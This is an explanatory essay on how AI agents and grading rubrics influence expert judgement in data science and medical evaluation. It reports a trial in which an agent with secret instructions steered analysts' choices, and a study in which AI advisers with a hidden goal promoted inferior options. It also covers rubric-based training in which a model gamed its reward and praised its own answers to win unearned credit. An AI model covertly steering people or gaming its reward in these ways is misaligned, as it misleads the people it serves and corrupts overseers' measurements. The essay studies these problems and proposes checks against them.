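The plain description covered how the intervention affects outcomes and when staff would use the predictions, but it did not state the target. That was enough for the newer models, which is encouraging because a nurse or caseworker could write such a description without any mathematics.

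But she has to know that the intervention changes the outcome. In the pneumonia project, the doctors could have described the extra care for asthmatic patients, but the people training the models knew about it only because the doctors told them. Writing a good request therefore still requires an expert's knowledge.

The assistants were also poor at pointing out what else the team needed to know. When told to train only on people who had not received the intervention, the newer models named any assumption behind that method in just 21% of their passing responses. A team that wants to know whether unrecorded reasons influenced past decisions will probably have to raise the question itself.

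The study covers one kind of fault and uses synthetic child-welfare and health records. Every request named the outcome column, so the experiment did not test whether an assistant would choose a good proxy. In the health setting that column was cost, so a response could pass even though cost is a poor proxy for need.

In that setting, the proxy is probably a worse fault than ignoring past decisions, because only about 0.9% of the patients were in the care programme. If enrolment changed a patient's yearly cost by $5,000, ignoring it would shift the average cost by only $45, though the error could be much larger among very sick patients, who are more likely to be enrolled. Ignoring past decisions can do far more damage at the hotline, which investigates about half its calls.

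### An agent with a hidden preference

Most data scientists who use an assistant would say they still make the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes this as the usual assumption about *agents*, assistants that can run code and carry out several steps unaided. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, using a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts worked with Anthropic's agent, Claude Code.

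The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a paid advisory service. The board was deciding whether to extend the service or close it. It would extend the service if farms became about 3–4% more productive, but it had not defined "productive". The analysts had to choose a measure of productivity, a method of comparison, which farms to include and how much weight to give each one. Each choice had two defensible options.

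A coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying anything, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets out the options, and a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), gives the results for each choice:

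| Choice | Options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison | Changes over time, or levels with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

Analysts matched the agent's preference 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had no influence. This means the agent's support raised an option's chance of being chosen by 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 60 to 83).

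The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but this had a smaller effect that could be due to chance. By then the earlier choices had largely determined the recommendation. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's preferences on those choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or close the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

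### Deference or indifference

These results do not necessarily mean that the analysts deferred too much. Someone with no preference between two reasonable options loses nothing by accepting the one suggested. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, reports that the agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, when many analysts probably had no view yet. In 39% of decisions, the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

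Indifference is only part of the explanation. In 38 cases an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its view. When the agent then disagreed, analysts switched 60% of the time, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan, then dropped two of the plan's choices when the agent argued against them. Analysts may have had good reasons to switch, since the agent did offer reasons, but it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, and a coin flip determined which option it argued for.

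It is hard to tell from the analysts' own accounts whether the agent persuaded them or they just went along with it. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. About half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Those who had followed the agent on every choice were about as confident as the rest.

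Most likely, the agent usually supplied a view where the analysts had none and sometimes overrode one they held. Even supplying a missing view is a problem when choosing a target. An analyst may not care whether productivity means yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost, but a farmer who has learned to grow the same crop with less fertiliser would care a great deal. Only the second measure would show the improvement. The analysts knew statistics but were new to farming, like a data scientist working without a subject-matter expert. The trial does not show how someone who knew farming would have responded to the same arguments.

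The study has other limits. It used a single task with synthetic data, nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years' experience, and the researchers registered their analysis plan after the first 17 participants had started. Agents also do not usually have secret instructions to take sides, but when the researchers ran the agent without an assigned preference, it still chose the same five options in 91% of runs. Many teams using the same agent could therefore end up with the same target without any of them having considered another.

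People can also follow an AI system towards an option that is plainly worse. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, with an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden goal of promoting an inferior option. They shifted preferences towards it by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions, and most people still called them helpful. Indifference cannot explain this result, but it provides little evidence about nurses because the participants were not choosing in a field they knew professionally.

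Working without the agent may not solve the problem. Another 11 analysts in the farming trial chose not to use AI, and 凤凰网 reports that six of them made errors serious enough to invalidate their results, compared with three of the 50 who used the agent. The group of 11 is very small, and because its members chose to be in it, they may have differed from the others in other ways. Still, a team might reasonably want an agent's help with the code but choose the outcome without it.

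### One question, many answers

Agents can also disagree with one another when they are told which quantity to estimate. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave agents a dataset, a hypothesis and a stated estimand, and left the rest of the analysis to them. One hypothesis was that football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Of the 29 human teams that had already studied that question with the same data, 20 found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

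The agents varied too. Of 4,946 runs, 3,303 passed an audit by another AI system, which rejected runs for faults such as invented results or the wrong estimand. Even the runs that passed often reached opposite conclusions. In a study of television news and political views, they disagreed about the direction of the effect because the agents adjusted for different variables and combined survey years differently.

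Bertran and colleagues also varied the agents' instructions. When they encouraged an agent to look for support, the share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible instead of implausible made only a modest difference. This may help explain why two other studies found different results. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned opposing beliefs often reported opposing conclusions from the same data. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), two coding agents' estimates barely changed when the prompt stated a belief about immigration, whereas human researchers' estimates did vary with their beliefs. How strongly a prompt urges an agent towards a conclusion may matter more than which belief it states, though the studies also used different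 tasks and models.

A more precise request may narrow the range. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) used a medical task in which an agent could wrongly adjust for follow-up visits and medication. Both came after the exposure under study, so adjusting for them could hide part of its effect. The researchers tried one request that named the total effect as the target and another that also pointed out the timing of the two variables. They concluded that a request's framing may have less influence when the user signals which analysis is right. The user must already know which analysis that is, as with the plain description in Zhang and Coston's experiment.

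A team building a predictive model should treat an agent's first answer as one of several it might have given. The hypothetical hospital could ask for five versions of its model, each using a different defensible definition of need, and see how many patients appear on all five lists. It could do the same with different weights in a composite target.

### What the user's knowledge adds

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined ordinary use in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to do and what would count as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A language model rated each user's expertise in the task, which is different from programming skill. An accountant who has never used Python can be rated an expert if she knows exactly which rules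 a script must enforce.

Among sessions of similar kind and value, those by novices ended in verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the field seems to help a lot. Occupation mattered less. Software workers reached verified success in about 30% of sessions and everyone else in about 26%.

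This supports involving a nurse, but less strongly than it first appears. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely people framed their requests and whether they corrected the agent, and these behaviours could also make a session look more successful. More importantly, success meant that users did what they had set out to do, with evidence such as passing tests. A data scientist who set out to predict cost and got working code would count as a success, even if the hospital needed to predict illness.

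In a smaller study, *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma and colleagues (2026) report on 20 professionals who completed the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. People with more expertise were more willing to leave parts unfinished so that they could break the task down and check the agent's output. Their expertise was in data science, so the study shows the value of being able to check an analysis, but not what subject-matter knowledge would add.

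### A procedure for checking the agent's work

A team can combine these findings into a short procedure, although researchers have tested only parts of it.

| Step | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| An expert chooses the outcome and writes down why, before seeing the agent's proposal | Untested as a remedy; in the farming trial, people with a stated preference still often switched |
| The request states the target, the decision it informs and how past decisions affected the records | Tested on 11 models for decision dependency, but not with working teams |
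| Someone reads which rows and columns the code uses | Untested as a routine, though Zhang and Coston found mismatches this way |
| The agent makes the best case for each alternative | Suggested after the farming trial; untested |
| The team repeats the analysis with other defensible choices | Shows how much results vary; no test of whether decisions improve |

The expert should write down her choice of target before she reads the agent's argument, because after reading a fluent case for emergency admissions as the target, she may find it hard to say what she would have chosen without it. She can still change her mind if the agent later raises a good objection, but she should record the objection and ask the agent for the case for her original choice. The person who approves the change should know the field, because the agent's preference is most likely to prevail when the approver has no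 reason to prefer either outcome, as may be true of a data scientist.

The third step takes less programming skill than it may seem. For the child-welfare hotline, the important part of the code might be two lines:

`train = calls[calls["screened_in"] == 0]`

`model.fit(train[features], train["re_referred"])`

The first line keeps only the calls that the county did not investigate. The second trains the model to predict re-referral from the chosen features. If the first line is missing and the second uses `calls` in place of `train`, the model will learn the risk under past decisions, regardless of the accompanying explanation. This check would not have identified the accepted alternatives, such as adding the decision as a feature, so a data scientist should explain any code that looks different.

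A caseworker can then go through the list behind `features` and check whether staff would know each item when the call comes in. She can also question the use of `re_referred` as the target, since code that handles the column correctly may still count a parent's repeated reports during a custody dispute as a sign of danger to the child.

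## Expert-written grading criteria for language models

A caseworker can question `re_referred` as a target because it is a named column in a dataset, but a system that writes answers has no such column. If someone asks a chatbot about a headache, there is no recorded correct reply, and two very different replies may both be good. Developers therefore ask experts to write down what a good answer should contain and must avoid. This list of criteria, often with weights, is called a *rubric*.

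### From criteria to a score

In medicine, experts often write a separate rubric for each question and give every criterion points, with negative points for errors and dangerous advice. A second language model, the *grader*, then checks which criteria an answer meets.

Suppose a man writes that his 74-year-old father takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and hit his head this morning. The father feels fine apart from a headache, and the son wants to know whether to give him ibuprofen. A doctor might write this rubric:

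| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the father needs emergency assessment today, even if he feels fine | +10 | Met | Not met |
| Advises against ibuprofen because it adds to the risk of bleeding | +5 | Met | Met |
| Lists warning signs such as confusion or vomiting | +3 | Not met | Met |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +2 | Not met | Met |
| Says it is safe to watch him at home | −8 | Not met | Met |

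Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the usual formula, which divides the points for the criteria an answer meets by the total of the positive points:

Answer A: (10 + 5) / 20 = 75%

Answer B: (5 + 3 + 2 − 8) / 20 = 10%

The last criterion makes a large difference. An answer like B that didn't mention hospital or staying at home would score 50%, although it would leave out what the son most needs to know.

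Developers can use the score to compare models or as a reward to train one. In both cases the rubric is a proxy for a good answer.

### HealthBench

The best-known medical rubrics are in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), the company developed it with 262 physicians across 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 health conversations. The Decoder reports 48,000 criteria, nearly ten per conversation. Each criterion belongs to one of five categories: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following.

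OpenAI used its model GPT-4.1 as the grader and compared its decisions with those of physicians. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, with both figures between 55% and 75%. Borgohain and Mariathas then analysed the physicians' 60,896 judgements and found that in 22.5% of cases the physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

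These judgements cover only the 34 consensus criteria, which OpenAI describes as validated by at least two physicians. The rest of HealthBench relies on criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations, so the comparison gives little direct evidence about how well GPT-4.1 applies them.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that very little of the variation in judgements came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians tended to agree about clearly good or bad answers and disagree about borderline ones. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or used ambiguous wording, but no higher when the medicine itself was uncertain. A team whose experts disagree could start by adding the missing facts to the question, but most of the disagreement would remain, because missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

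Scores reported by OpenAI rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 59.8% for o3 and 67.2% for the "thinking" version of GPT-5. GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on the consensus criteria alone, so most of the room for improvement was in the criteria written for single conversations, which also had the least validation.

An average score can hide unreliable answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that worst-case performance was a third lower than average performance, and that models remained unreliable in emergencies and at asking for missing context. Someone has to decide whether success means a good typical answer or an acceptable worst one, and the worst answer matters more to a patient with a head injury.

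### Successors and scores in 2026

OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which tests answers to clinicians' own questions. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership) reports that about a third of the benchmark's examples come from physicians who were looking for weaknesses in the models, and that the benchmark over-represents the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in a version of ChatGPT for clinicians and 48.1 without it. Physicians' answers, written with unlimited time and internet access, scored 43.7.

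OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, reports that the model scored 63.4% on a test OpenAI built. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.9%, GPT-5.6 Sol 60.5%, Claude Fable 5.1 58.1%, Claude Opus 5 56.4% and Gemini 3.8 Flash 52.1%. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself and graded their answers with GPT-5.4.

Models score higher than physicians on this test, even though many of its cases came from a search for the models' weaknesses, which should lower their scores. But their lead may partly reflect how rubrics award points. A physician answering a colleague might leave out what the colleague already knows, while a model that covers everything has more chances to meet a criterion. OpenAI partly addressed this concern by adjusting the September scores for length. Having other physicians choose the better answer without seeing the rubric would address more of it.

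Hisada and colleagues describe how other groups have built medical rubrics. ClinConsensus calibrates its measure against answers by Chinese physicians. In MedDialogRubrics, a language model drafts criteria from guidelines and experts refine them. LiveMedBench generates its criteria automatically from online consultations.

### What a benchmark score measures

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies construct validity, including content, convergent and discriminant validity, to benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematical reasoning as an example. If MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure it, models' scores on them should show some convergence. The correlations between benchmark scores also have to distinguish one ability from another, because a general factor such as a model's size might raise every score.

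Hisada and colleagues tested something close to content validity by adapting 79 HealthBench conversations for use in Japan. A plain translation kept foreign emergency numbers, blood-pressure guidelines and insurance rules. In a case about cough syrup, replacing the drug's name was not enough, because the Japanese product has different ingredients and the criterion would have penalised an accurate description of them. Physicians therefore adapted the rubrics to Japanese practice, and the researchers graded 18 models with both versions.

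The translated and adapted rubrics ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.82. But on the criteria that the adaptation changed, 17.7% of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3% when the grader repeated its work. A developer who looked only at the ranking would have little reason to doubt the translated rubric. The flipped verdicts matter more to a Japanese hospital that wants to know whether a model gives safe advice in Japan.

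The project also shows that experts may now write little of a rubric themselves. GPT-5.5 drafted the Japanese version from the original criteria and Japanese sources. Specialists accepted its proposal for 80.7% of the criteria and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Two other physicians then reviewed each case without knowing where the wording came from. They flagged 5.0% of the accepted drafts, compared with 14.1% of the criteria that specialists had left as plain translations. This is good evidence that the drafts were usable, but it does not show what the specialists would have written without them. The farming trial suggests that professionals readily adopt a reasonable proposal when they see it first.

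### What one team used in place of experts

The chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues observed from June to August 2025 shows how experts' role in a rubric can shrink even when developers value them. Before the study began, the three developers had already held a design workshop and interviewed several of the experts, who were consultants advising the university's lecturers. The developers still had difficulty getting enough of the experts' time.

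| What the team needed | What it first wanted | What it used |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of good advice | Recordings of real consultations | More than 130 typed dialogues in which experts advised a chatbot playing a lecturer |
| Training data | The experts' dialogues | 1,000 synthetic dialogues modelled on them |
| Grading criteria | Criteria specific to teaching | A draft by the developers, based on online guides, which experts edited in three workshops |
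| Ratings of answers | Experts' ratings | Ratings by developers and a language model |

The team had a sensible reason for each substitution. Recording real consultations would have required consent and might have discouraged lecturers from speaking freely, and four staged consultations produced too little usable text. But together the substitutions formed a chain of proxies like the one in the car-finance project. The team had no time to evaluate the synthetic dialogues directly, so it examined only the answers of the chatbot trained on them. It also used a language model to judge the simulated lecturer against criteria that a developer had written.

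The developers adjusted the grader's instructions until its rankings came closer to those of experts and developers. Even then, adding something to the prompt could change its scores.

They also used the scores to judge the criteria. If nearly every answer got full marks on a criterion, they suspected that it was unimportant and looked for one that separated their chatbot from a standard GPT model. This is reasonable for comparing two models but a poor way to define a good answer. One consultant stressed that lecturers sometimes confide problems that could harm their careers. Even if every answer in a test respected such confidences, a criterion on confidentiality would be worth keeping, because the next version of the chatbot might not respect them.

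### Criteria that change when experts see answers

In the workshops, experts saw the chatbot's answers next to the grader's ratings and found cases where they disagreed with the ratings. In response, they clarified the wording of the criteria, refined the scales and added context. Fourati and colleagues would call this refining a target.

Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements* reports that OpenAI's physicians review answers, identify ways in which models fail and develop criteria. These criteria are probably good at catching the mistakes of the models whose answers the physicians reviewed, but a later model may make different mistakes.

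A team should therefore expect to revise its rubric, and should regrade old answers whenever it does. Otherwise a rise in the score could come from the rubric's new wording. For the warfarin question, a doctor who read an answer like B might raise the penalty for recommending observation at home from 8 points to 15. B's score would then fall from 10% to −25%, even though the answer was the same.

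### Training a model on the score

When the score is used as a reward, the model writes several answers to the same question, the grader scores them, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. This extends reinforcement learning to questions that have no single correct answer for a computer to check. It can also lead to reward misspecification, because training reinforces whatever raises the score.

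Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the extent of this problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions. For each subject they compared a cheap grader, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of three frontier models from different companies checked the results but was not used in training.

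At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected.

| Grader used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

With the weaker grader, late in training the model mostly learned to get credit it had not earned. Its reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. On HealthBench, the medical model trained with this grader peaked at 29.3% and then lost a quarter of its gain. The one trained with the stronger grader reached 31.6% and was still improving when training ended.

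In 36% of the cases where graders wrongly gave credit, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. For example, a grader might credit an answer that advises against ibuprofen but never mentions bleeding. In another 35%, the grader treated an unstated point as stated, and in the remaining 29% it accepted a related but different claim or a mere mention of the topic. The stronger grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. Experts should be able to reduce the first kind of mistake by splitting compound criteria into separate ones, although this makes the rubric longer.

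Models can also raise their scores by praising their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that a grader could give high scores to answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. At one stage of training, all eight answers received full marks on 41.2% of questions, so the rubric score could not be used to tell better answers from worse ones on those questions.

### When the grader is right and the rubric is incomplete

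A better grader solved only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader with those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged the answers without it.

On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers improved by 1.07 points in completeness but became worse in factual correctness (by 0.85), relevance (1.10), conciseness (2.91) and overall quality (1.02). They were also much longer and contained more incorrect claims.

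The likely explanation is that listing what an answer should include is easier than listing everything it should avoid. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9% depended on the answer being correct or leaving something out. During training, the share of criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for the second. The study did not test whether changing the balance would fix the problem, so the cause remains uncertain.

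The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a software-generated collection, and experts might have written better ones. But HealthBench's physician-written criteria have a milder version of the same imbalance, with 76% of their weight on presence. Judgments made with and without the rubric also disagreed on HealthBench. A developer who relied on HealthBench scores alone would have seen only steady improvement.

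A more serious limitation is that the judges were language models, which may share a dislike of long answers that patients or doctors would not have. The increase in incorrect claims is harder to dismiss as a matter of the judges' taste. Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each version of the training only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

### Changing the rubric or the training

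Researchers have proposed several remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) found that rubric rewards rose and then declined on questions unlike those in training, as earlier work had found with other learned rewards. It proposes leaving out some criteria at random at each step, which makes it harder for the model to specialise in one fixed list. *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects in the rubric and repairs them before training.

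*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) discusses grouping criteria so that an answer earns their points only if it meets all of them. This would keep easy criteria from making up for a missed critical one, as they did in the warfarin example. If the doctor grouped the advice to seek emergency care with the advice against ibuprofen, the answer that never mentioned hospital would lose its five points for the ibuprofen advice and fall from 50% to 25%. Grouping matters because models may do worst on the most important criteria. Hisada and colleagues cite a study of 184 criteria written by clinicians in which models most often failed the ones with the highest weight. But a group is a compound criterion, the kind that graders most often credit wrongly, so the grader should check each part separately and a formula should combine the results.

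Experts are needed to decide which criteria are critical and to notice what the rubric leaves out. Before adopting a newly trained model, a team could show doctors pairs of answers, one from before training and one from after, without showing them the rubric or telling them which is which. If the doctors prefer the older answers even though the rubric score has gone up, their reasons are the best available source of new criteria. The team should permanently keep some of the questions out of training so that it can repeat the comparison after the next revision.
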